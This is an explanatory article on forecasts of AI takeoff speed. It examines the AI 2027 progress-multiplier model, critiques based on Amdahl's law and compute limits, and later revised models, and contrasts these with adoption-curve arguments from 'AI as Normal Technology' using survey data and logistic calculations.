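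In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They consider this unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation. They had also divided the estimates between them and didn't have time to each make every estimate independently. Both found the overall ranges plausible, but the forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

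### What the forecast leaves out

Kokotajlo and Lifland hold computing power constant by assuming the company gets no new chips for training or experiments after March 2027. They wanted to know whether better software alone could drive a takeoff, because a company can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips take a long time to manufacture in large numbers. More computing power would make takeoff faster by letting the company train larger models and run more experiments.

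In a ten-month takeoff, leaving out new chips may not matter much, because there is little time to make and install them. It matters far more in the slow runs, in some of which the company spends more than a century using 2027 hardware to try to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. The long tail of dates after 2100 therefore comes partly from holding computing power constant. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced this forecast, allows computing power to grow.

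The forecast also doesn't include separate time for training a new model. The last gap is 0.16 years, or about two months, which is shorter than a typical training run for a leading model today. In *AI 2027*, the company avoids this delay by continuing to train existing models instead of starting from scratch. The AI Futures Project later added training time to its forecasting model and found that this reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff.

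The takeoff forecast's simulation also has no input that could represent political delays or accidents. Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly exclude both from the companion forecast, but the takeoff forecast states no such exclusion. The simulation therefore can't represent the *AI 2027* ending in which a committee of officials and company leaders votes to slow down.

Such a delay would change a faster takeoff more. A six-month pause would lengthen a ten-month takeoff by more than half, but one lasting almost 24 years by only about 2%. The timing of the pause would also matter. Six months of research at a multiplier of 5 equals two and a half human-only years, while at 250 it equals 125 years, more than all the research in the median forecast.

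## Whether the progress multiplier is an assumption or a finding

In the April 2025 takeoff forecast, the multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 are inputs, and the ten-month takeoff follows from them. Critics have since argued that research can't speed up that much, because some part of it will always hold back the rest.

### Work that doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose AI can instantly do four days of a researcher's five-day week but can't help with the fifth. The week's work then takes one day, so research goes five times as fast, and better AI for the first four days' work can't speed it up any further.

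If a fraction *s* of the work gets no faster and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. However large *k* becomes, the result stays below 1/*s*. The table shows how much of a 40-hour week could stay at human speed at each of the forecast's multipliers, even if AI did everything else instantly.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Work left at human speed |
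|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | Just under 10 minutes |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 72 seconds |

Newman made this objection in 2025 in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, and returned to it in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* after a long exchange with readers. He pointed out that building a model involves much more than designing and running experiments. Companies also collect data, write tests and build simulated environments for training, and a model for health care may need doctors to judge its answers. If AI were bad at even a few of these jobs, a multiplier of 250 would be out of reach.

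Newman had claimed that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestones rule this out by definition. A superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at whichever part of research would otherwise be the bottleneck, and he thought this would probably require it to be better than people at almost everything except vision. It also works 30 times as fast as a person, so it speeds up even the tasks it does no better than a person. Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim.

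But a more capable AI also takes longer to build, so the argument shifted to how many years humans would need to build it without AI. If the broad definition raises the human-only time between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher from four years to 20, that stage takes two calendar years with AI's help instead of about five months. The company also has to build the superhuman coder first, without one to help.

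How much longer this takes depends on how evenly AI improves. Lifland doesn't expect coding to run far ahead of other skills. He argued that a coding project that takes people months has few intermediate results a computer can check, so training AI to do it may be about as hard as training AI for less clear-cut work. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would have to be close to AGI, which is a reason to expect such a coder later.

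Lifland also expected an AI that had mastered long research projects to pick up other fields quickly. He admitted that the forecast hadn't justified this step thoroughly "because we didn't get around to it". He preferred to treat data collection separately from the multiplier, so a company could have a multiplier of 25 and still be waiting for doctors to return their answers.

### A fixed supply of chips

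Even an AI that outperforms people at every task has to wait for experiments to run. How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that one input replaces the other equally easily whatever the mix. If *L* is research labour, *C* is computing power, both start at 1, and both have equal weight, the speed of research is

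*S* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily labour replaces chips. At ρ = 1 the two are interchangeable. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcer input limits research. If *C* stays at 1 and ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the speed of research approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*, which has no ceiling.

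| Research labour | Speed at ρ = −1 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 6 | 10 |
| 900 times | 2.00 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited |

The 900-fold labour of superhuman AI researchers would produce the forecast's multiplier of 25 by itself only if ρ were about −0.03. A multiplier of 2,000 would exceed the ceiling unless ρ were greater than about −0.09.

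But better research taste can raise the limit on the speedup. If AI chose experiments that were ten times as valuable, each chip would do the work of ten, and unlimited labour at ρ = −1 would make research 20 times as fast instead of twice. Greenblatt thought better taste and flawless execution might make experiments more than 100 times as useful. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company was ten times better than the median one at using computing power. If an AI were ahead of the best employee by two such tenfold gaps, it would be 100 times better than that employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated only about a tenfold gain from research taste alone.

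One of Newman's readers used a thought experiment to argue for high multipliers. An AI company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 employees, all of them average researchers who think at a hundredth of normal speed, would presumably make much slower progress than OpenAI. By the same reasoning, a company with much faster, better and more numerous researchers should make much faster progress.

This doesn't settle the matter, because someone could be right about the slow company and still be wrong about the fast one. In the formula, at ρ = 0, dividing labour by 100 makes research ten times slower, and multiplying it by 100 makes research ten times faster. At ρ = −1, the same cut makes research about 50 times slower, but the same increase only doubles its speed.

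Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a value for ρ without saying so. They estimated that researchers with a tenth of the chips would work at 40% of their usual speed, then assumed that every further tenfold cut would reduce the speed by the same proportion. The formula gives this result when ρ = 0 and chips have about 40% of the weight. On that curve, 900 times as much labour makes research 60 times as fast, and adding labour can speed it up without limit. But a curve with ρ = −1 and a sixth of the weight on chips also gives 40% speed with a tenth of the chips, and it limits research to six times its usual speed, however much labour is added.

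Company records are not necessarily a better source than polls, because two economists could study the same records and get different answers. Suppose a company has ten times as many chips as before, and its largest models also need ten times as much computing power to train. An economist who counts chips will conclude that researchers have ten times as much to work with, but one who counts how many full-size models they can train will conclude that they have no more than before. If research then speeds up, the first can credit the chips, while the second has to credit the researchers and will think labour replaces chips more easily. Which count is right depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

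The value of ρ might also change. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments, which is one reason he thinks takeoff will be faster than his later model suggests.

### Speed-ups before the superhuman coder

AI can also speed up research before it automates coding, and Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast includes this speedup in every run. The blogger titotal examined the forecast's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In the simulation, a calendar day brings slightly more than a day of research at the 2024 rate. That progress improves the AI, so the next day brings slightly more again.

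In the forecast's "exponential" version, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at regular intervals. In the "superexponential" version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The computational physicist titotal pointed out that AI's growing help with research speeds up both, so even the "exponential" version grows faster than an exponential.

The superexponential version accelerates both because each doubling of task length takes less time than the last and because AI helps with the research. The first effect alone makes task length infinite within a fixed time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, whatever task length AI starts from. A Reddit user replaced the starting length of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

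titotal also ran the simulated speed-up backwards. The research speed, about 1.1 at the start of the forecast, fell to about 0.6 in 2022. By titotal's calculation, this makes current progress 66% faster than in 2022 (the rounded speeds imply more than 80%), while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help since then was between 3% and 30%. To start from no help in 2022 and reach 1.1 by 2025, the same formula would have to end at only 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrives.

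A formula can fail for 2022 and still work for 2027, since AI gave researchers little help before chatbots and coding assistants became common. But those earlier years were the only ones anybody could check it against. If they are excluded, the larger speed-ups it gives for later years depend on the forecasters' judgement.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that they should have explained the acceleration in the "exponential" version, and they awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They hadn't looked deeply into the criticism of the early speed-ups, which they said mostly concerned an older version of the model, and they still found the effect of AI's help intuitively reasonable. They also defended including influences for which they had no data, arguing that a model without them would omit too much that matters. Six months later they published a new model with much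 smaller early speed-ups.

### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model calculates the multiplier from estimates of coding ability, research taste and computing power, so the user no longer enters a value for each milestone. The AI Futures Project divides the model into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model extends the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research. In the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher. This goes faster if the automated coder already has good taste when it arrives, or if the company has enough chips to use almost instant coding well. In the third stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

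With Lifland's median inputs, the new model moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The earlier model's "exponential" version had given September 2028, a little over three years before the new date. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
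| New estimates, mainly of how task length grows | 1 year |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Treating chips for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest item includes a correction for diminishing returns. In the earlier model, AI that doubled the speed of research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, as if research never got harder. The item also includes lower speed-ups along the way. About half of that reduction came from fixing the interpolation error that Lifland and Jurkovic had reported.

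The project says these modelling changes affected its views more than the new evidence since April. About two years of its forecast had therefore depended on the early speed-ups, at a time when its forecasters believed AI was making research only about 10% faster.

The new model also changed what happens after AI automates research. In the takeoff forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if research taste is the only thing improving. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, enough to raise a multiplier of 2 to about 2,000, would take 19 months at the old ratio and 13 years at the new one. More chips and better coding would shorten the 13 years, and the new model includes both, unlike the takeoff forecast.

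Most of the difference comes from the estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based the new estimate on how fast AI had moved from the level of weak human performers to strong ones in other fields, and it is still very uncertain. In 38% of the simulations, better taste alone makes doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the takeoff forecast.

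With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's ability to design and manufacture better hardware.

The multiplier is now an output of the model, but the AI Futures Project says data supports only some of the inputs and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on when coding would be automated. He expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought settling how to model takeoff mattered more than refining the inputs.

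### From task length to coding speed

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised the forecasts again, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the fast growth in task length seen since 2024. Both forecasters had previously assumed that task length doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half.

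Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stayed at four months, this change alone would bring the forecast date forward by about six months. He did not derive either requirement from a measurement.

A weakness of the method was that nobody knew which task length would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

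A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026, that the part of the uplift above 1 doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when engineers were 20 times as fast. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other starting points give different dates:

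| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Time until 20 times | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Because growth is exponential, even a large disagreement about the present value moves the date by less than three years. The doubling time has a greater effect. If it were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's starting point of 2 would give a date of early 2030.

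The three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but admit they may have favoured their existing views without realising it. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs for that method.

All three methods estimate when the automated coder will arrive. They provide much less evidence about whether the multiplier can later reach 250, which depends more on research taste. The forecasters had some evidence on taste from P-Zero Research, whose preliminary tests put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland responded by making AI's taste improve slightly faster in his version of the model and raising his estimate of the best researcher's advantage over the median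 one from 3.7 to 4.

In August, the forecasts for the automated coder moved slightly earlier overall. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their documentation implied the opposite.

They also compared events with *AI 2027* and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the story's speed. The multiplier was further behind than most of their other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the story began. This comparison tests the early part of the story, where multipliers are below 2.

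### Measured speed-ups

In December 2025, Kokotajlo had said he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than task length if somebody had measured uplift well every six months. The measurements he and his colleagues used in August were less regular, and their results differ widely.

METR runs an experiment in which open-source developers do some of their own tasks with AI and some without. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR found that AI made the developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. This design avoids asking developers to guess how much AI helps them, but it depends on their willingness to work without it. METR (2026) reports that more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

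Such choices can hide much of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts five to 54 minutes and the other five to 30 minutes. AI makes the developer 1.43 times as fast across all ten, but if the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will show a speedup of only 1.11 times. METR therefore thinks it is missing both the developers who expect most from AI and the tasks on which AI helps most.

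Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In an internal survey in April 2026, the geometric mean of their estimates was that AI made them four times as fast. In an earlier survey, about a model released in September 2025, the median estimate was 1.25 times. If both are right, the gain over working without AI grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But some of that increase could come from comparing a median with a geometric mean, or from comparing different groups, since the earlier survey covered 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool.

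Lifland and colleagues suspect that the employees exaggerate, but argue that exaggeration affects the growth rate only if it is increasing. It might be increasing, because people who let AI write most of their code have less and less recent experience of working without it. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is longer than the surveys imply, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

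Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined contributions to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from April 2025 to mid-June 2026. It had AI models estimate how much work the contributions would have taken an unaided engineer. The results suggest that AI is helping, but Epoch AI says they are not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same engineers would actually have taken without AI. The models' estimates were also noisy, so Epoch AI sorted them into broad groups.

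All of these measure coding, whereas the progress multiplier covers the whole research effort. Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7 times speed-up comes closer because it covers all the labour in AI research, but it is one person's judgement and leaves out time spent waiting for experiments.

A rough conversion shows how much difference this makes, assuming coding takes up half of researchers' working time. If AI makes coding four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated, Amdahl's law gives a 1.6-fold increase in research labour. With a fixed supply of chips and equal weights, research as a whole becomes 1.23 to 1.26 times as fast for any ρ from −1 to 0. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold coding speedup would give a multiplier of about 1.15. The true figures could be higher if researchers switch to projects that need more code and fewer chips.

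The range from 1.23 to 1.26 is so narrow that even a very good measurement today could hardly distinguish a limit of double the research speed, even with unlimited labour, from no limit at all. The speeds in the two cases differ clearly only when AI supplies many times as much labour as people do.

A company could measure its multiplier more directly by having some research teams work without AI for several months, with the same number of chips per person as everyone else. Those teams would have to avoid any code or discoveries their colleagues had made with AI, or the comparison would understate AI's effect. The company would also have to accept slower work from some of its best researchers, and the more AI was helping them, the less willing a company in a race would be to do that.

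## How adoption curves produce a slow pace

The progress multiplier describes research inside a few AI companies. People who expect AI to change the world slowly mostly study what happens outside those companies, in the hospitals, factories and ministries that have to adopt AI. They count users, compare AI with older technologies, and build models that advance one year or one budget cycle at a time. These methods can produce a slow pace, just as a three-month turn produces a fast one.

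### Four stages, each with its own limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to be transformative, like electricity and the internet. They expect the transformation to take decades, because a new AI method has to pass through four stages before it changes most people's lives.

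| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model | Shortages of hardware, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | Costly errors, and knowledge that organisations never wrote down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | The time people need to change their habits and learn the risks |
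| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | The time firms need to reorganise and governments need to change the rules |

Self-driving cars show how dangerous errors can slow a product's development. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed people within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how much they could scale up each round.

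A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known until a doctor already suspects the condition. Developers often discover such failures only after people start using a product, so development has to alternate with use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this loop to take decades, as it did with computers and the internet, however fast new methods arrive. In wargame terms, their forecast has long turns that don't get shorter as AI improves.

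The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes the length of that turn. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or 20 hours. It argues that AI takes longer because it needs more data to learn the same thing, a weakness that researchers could reduce. This is a good reply about the time needed for learning, but a weaker one about the time needed for showing that the AI drives safely. An AI that learned to drive in 20 hours would still have to cover many millions of miles before anyone could compare its rate of fatal accidents with that of human drivers.

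### The factories that waited 40 years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the owner had to arrange the machines around the engine. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little.

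The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change hiring and training. Nobody knew in advance how best to do this, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

This history shows that people can have a technology for decades before they benefit much from it. It is weaker evidence of how long AI will take, because some of the 40 years went into building power stations and new factories, while a firm can start using a chatbot the day it comes out. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a post in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deliver new AI to users almost instantly. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations still have to change how they work.

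A forecaster who models AI adoption on electricity has assumed, before looking at any data on AI, that it will take decades. Using smartphones as the model would imply much faster adoption.

### The logistic curve

Surveys of AI use let forecasters measure the pace of adoption instead of inferring it from history. To project survey results into the future, forecasters often use a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from, is fastest when half of potential users have adopted the technology, and slows as fewer people are left to join. Narayanan and Kapoor argue from stages and history and don't fit a logistic curve, but a forecaster can use one to put dates on the gradual diffusion they expect.

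If *a* is the share of firms that use AI, *m* is the date when half of them do, and every firm will eventually adopt it, then

*a* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

The growth rate *k* sets the pace. The odds of use, *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), grow by the same factor every year, and *k* is the yearly rise in their natural logarithm. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so getting from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 ÷ *k* years.

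The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. The odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, which gives a *k* of about 0.38 per year. At that rate, adoption takes about 12 years to go from 10% to 90%.

The starting month also affects the result. WeWork's analysis of the same survey, in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, gives 17.7% for January 2026 and 21.7% for July. The same four-point rise took six months instead of eight, which makes *k* 0.51 and shortens the 12 years to less than nine. Two-week figures also fluctuate. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share "hovered between 17% and 20%" from December to early May.

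Newer figures make the curve steeper again. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share had reached 24.6% by mid-October. Measured from January, *k* is 0.56, so getting from 10% to 90% takes about eight years.

In the next survey, the share fell to 24.2%. The Census Bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order from President Trump. The share of firms that said they didn't know whether they used it jumped from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name was the reason. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27% to 28%.

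An earlier change to the question had a much larger effect. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Treating those two figures as one series would give an adoption time of less than two years.

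### The series sets the pace

The two sides of the debate cite different adoption figures. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%.

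Other surveys fall in between. One by the US Chamber of Commerce found that the share of small businesses using AI had nearly tripled in three years, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projects that the share of firms using AI in its member states will rise from 20.3% in 2025 to about 45% by 2030.

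For individuals, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, 21 months after the release of ChatGPT. A logistic curve can't start at zero, so the table assumes that 1% were using it at the release.

| Who is using AI | Rise | *k* | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors seeking a second opinion, 2023 to 2024 | 11% to 12% | 0.10 | 45 |
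| Firms in OECD countries, 2025 to 2030 (projected) | 20.3% to 45% | 0.23 | 19 |
| US firms, November 2025 to July 2026 | 18% to 22% | 0.38 | 12 |
| US firms, January to October 2026 | 17.7% to 24.6% | 0.56 | 8 |
| US small businesses, 2023 to 2026 | 23% to 66% | 0.62 | 7 |
| US firms with at least 250 employees, February to October 2026 | 30% to 40% | 0.66 | 7 |
| US adults, November 2022 to August 2024 | 1% (assumed) to 40% | 2.4 | 2 |
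| Legal professionals, over one year | 19% to 79% | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The same formula gives estimates from a year and a half to 45 years. Some of these estimates are sensitive to small errors in the data. If 5% of adults had used generative AI at the start, the estimate for adults would rise from two years to three, and a one-point rise among doctors could easily be noise. But most of the spread is real, because a lawyer can try a chatbot over lunch, while a firm may have to check its contracts, data and insurance first.

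Two measures can disagree about the level of adoption and still imply the same pace. Ramp, which sells corporate cards, counts a business as using AI if it pays for an AI product. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put the share at 46.6% in January, more than double the official figure. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives Ramp's figure for September as 55.9%. That rise implies a *k* of 0.56, the same as in the Census survey from January to October, but Ramp's sample is further along the curve. At that rate, Ramp's series would reach 90% in early 2030 and the Census series in late 2032.

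People and firms can count as AI users while using it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise note that among the 40% of American adults who used AI, use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

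Goldman Sachs found a similar gap among small businesses that had taken part in its training programme: 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). A firm that answers yes to the Census Bureau may therefore have added AI without reorganising its work around it, much as a factory might install electric lights without rebuilding its production line.

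The AI Futures Project thinks hours of use are a poor measure of importance. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, several news outlets reported that an AI might have suggested the formula, though the government denied that it had. If it had, a single session would have been enough to influence trade policy. The objection is fair, but it also means that no adoption curve, fast or slow, measures the effects of AI on a few powerful users.

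### What the curve holds fixed

A simple logistic curve has a constant growth rate, *k*, but in the survey data *k* changes over time. In the Goldman Sachs survey, use rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026, so *k* fell from 0.97 to 0.61. In the Census survey, *k* has risen recently, but a few months of data can't show whether the rise will last.

The forecaster also has to know the ceiling, which the table above sets at 100% by assuming that every firm, doctor and lawyer will eventually use AI. If only half of American firms ever found a use for it, the rise from 18% to 22% would imply a *k* of 0.50. Adoption would then reach nine-tenths of its ceiling sooner, but it would level off at half of all firms.

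The basic curve assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own adoption, and this is the assumption that matters most for takeoff. At a constant *k* of 0.38, American firms would take nine years to go from 22% to 90% adoption. If better AI made *k* rise by 25% a year, they would take only five. This feedback is a milder version of the one in an intelligence explosion.

AI may speed up its own adoption somewhat. The AI Futures Project argues that people can consult AI much as they would consult a colleague, so they adopt it without waiting for their employer to buy a system and train them. It also expects superintelligence to help cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay, because earlier technology had already made them efficient. The remaining delays often come from regulation or people failing to coordinate. For example, American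 air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

So far, the data fits either view. A gradual rise in *k* could come from better AI, cheaper AI or fashion, and the Census survey has used its current type of question for only a year.

### Growth models that move a year at a time

Economists often run growth models in annual steps, partly because much of their data is annual. A simple model calculates the year's output from the workers, capital and technology available at the start of the year. Part of that output becomes investment, which adds to production the following year. A one-year delay is reasonable for power stations and ports, which take at least that long to build.

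An annual time-step is less reasonable for software that helps write better software, because January's discoveries can speed up February's research. A model that sets the speed of research each January and holds it until December leaves out this effect. Running the AI 2027 takeoff forecast with annual steps, and its median estimates unchanged, shows how much difference this makes.

With yearly steps, the progress multiplier stays at its starting value of 5 throughout the first year, which completes five of the 118 human-only years of research. The multiplier is 28 for the second year, which completes 28 more. In the third year it is about 313, so the remaining 85 take just over three months. Takeoff therefore lasts 2.3 years instead of the original ten months. If the modeller looks only at year-end figures, superintelligence doesn't appear until the end of the third year. With monthly steps,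 takeoff lasts about 13 months.

Annual steps do not distort a slow forecast in this way. If the multiplier stays at 5, takeoff lasts almost 24 years whether the model uses monthly or annual steps. Long steps therefore slow only the forecasts in which AI progress would have accelerated. A modeller can check for this by rerunning the model with shorter steps, which usually takes a few minutes.

### Budgets as time-steps

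Defence ministries plan in steps too. The US president normally sends Congress a budget request early each year for the fiscal year that starts in October. Suppose a military planner realises in March 2027, just after that year's request has gone in, that the armed forces need a new defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. The next regular request goes in early in 2028, and the money becomes available in October 2028 at the earliest. If choosing a supplier takes a year and delivery takes another, the first military units get the system in late 2030.

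At the recent pace of AI progress, the 19 months from March 2027 to October 2028 are a long time. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it will grow about 27-fold before the ministry can spend anything. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder and superintelligence both arrive between one budget request and the next.

If a plan describes AI once per annual budget and treats it as fixed until the next one, AI will appear to change once a year. The planner may conclude that there is time to respond, but the budget calendar reflects only how fast the ministry can buy things, and a rival's AI can improve between budgets.

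Ministries can also move faster than forecast. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year before the equivalent event in *AI 2027*. This is evidence of fast purchasing but not yet of fast diffusion, which would require changes in how the military fights. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't settle how fast military diffusion will be, because it leaves out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own.

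### Whether a laboratory can skip the curve

People who expect an intelligence explosion have a more basic objection to adoption curves, which is that AI research doesn't need wide adoption. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone, and already use their latest models. If one of them automates its research, the speed of that research doesn't depend on whether professions such as dentistry have adopted AI.

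Figures from one company support this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the starting share was 3%, the logistic formula implies that the climb from 10% to 90% would take a little more than a year. The 80% figure is the company's own, and writing code is only part of research, but it suggests that a survey of American businesses can't be used to predict how fast an AI company will adopt AI.

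Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods might improve very quickly, but they argue that benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it, and that self-improvement can't remove obstacles that lie outside the AI. A company with an excellent AI for designing drugs would still have to test the drugs on people. They also doubt that a laboratory can build AI that matches people at everything without a great deal of real-world experience, which takes time to collect. In a footnote to their newsletter post, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

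The drug example is convincing for drugs, but less so for work that an AI company can do and check on its own computers, including much of AI research, or for harm that one careless or hostile user could cause. The adoption curve is a sound basis for forecasting productivity in the wider economy, at least while AI resembles today's. It does not limit what happens inside a company, so the argument about pace there still depends on chips, experiments and research taste.

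### What the two groups agree about

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, they published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

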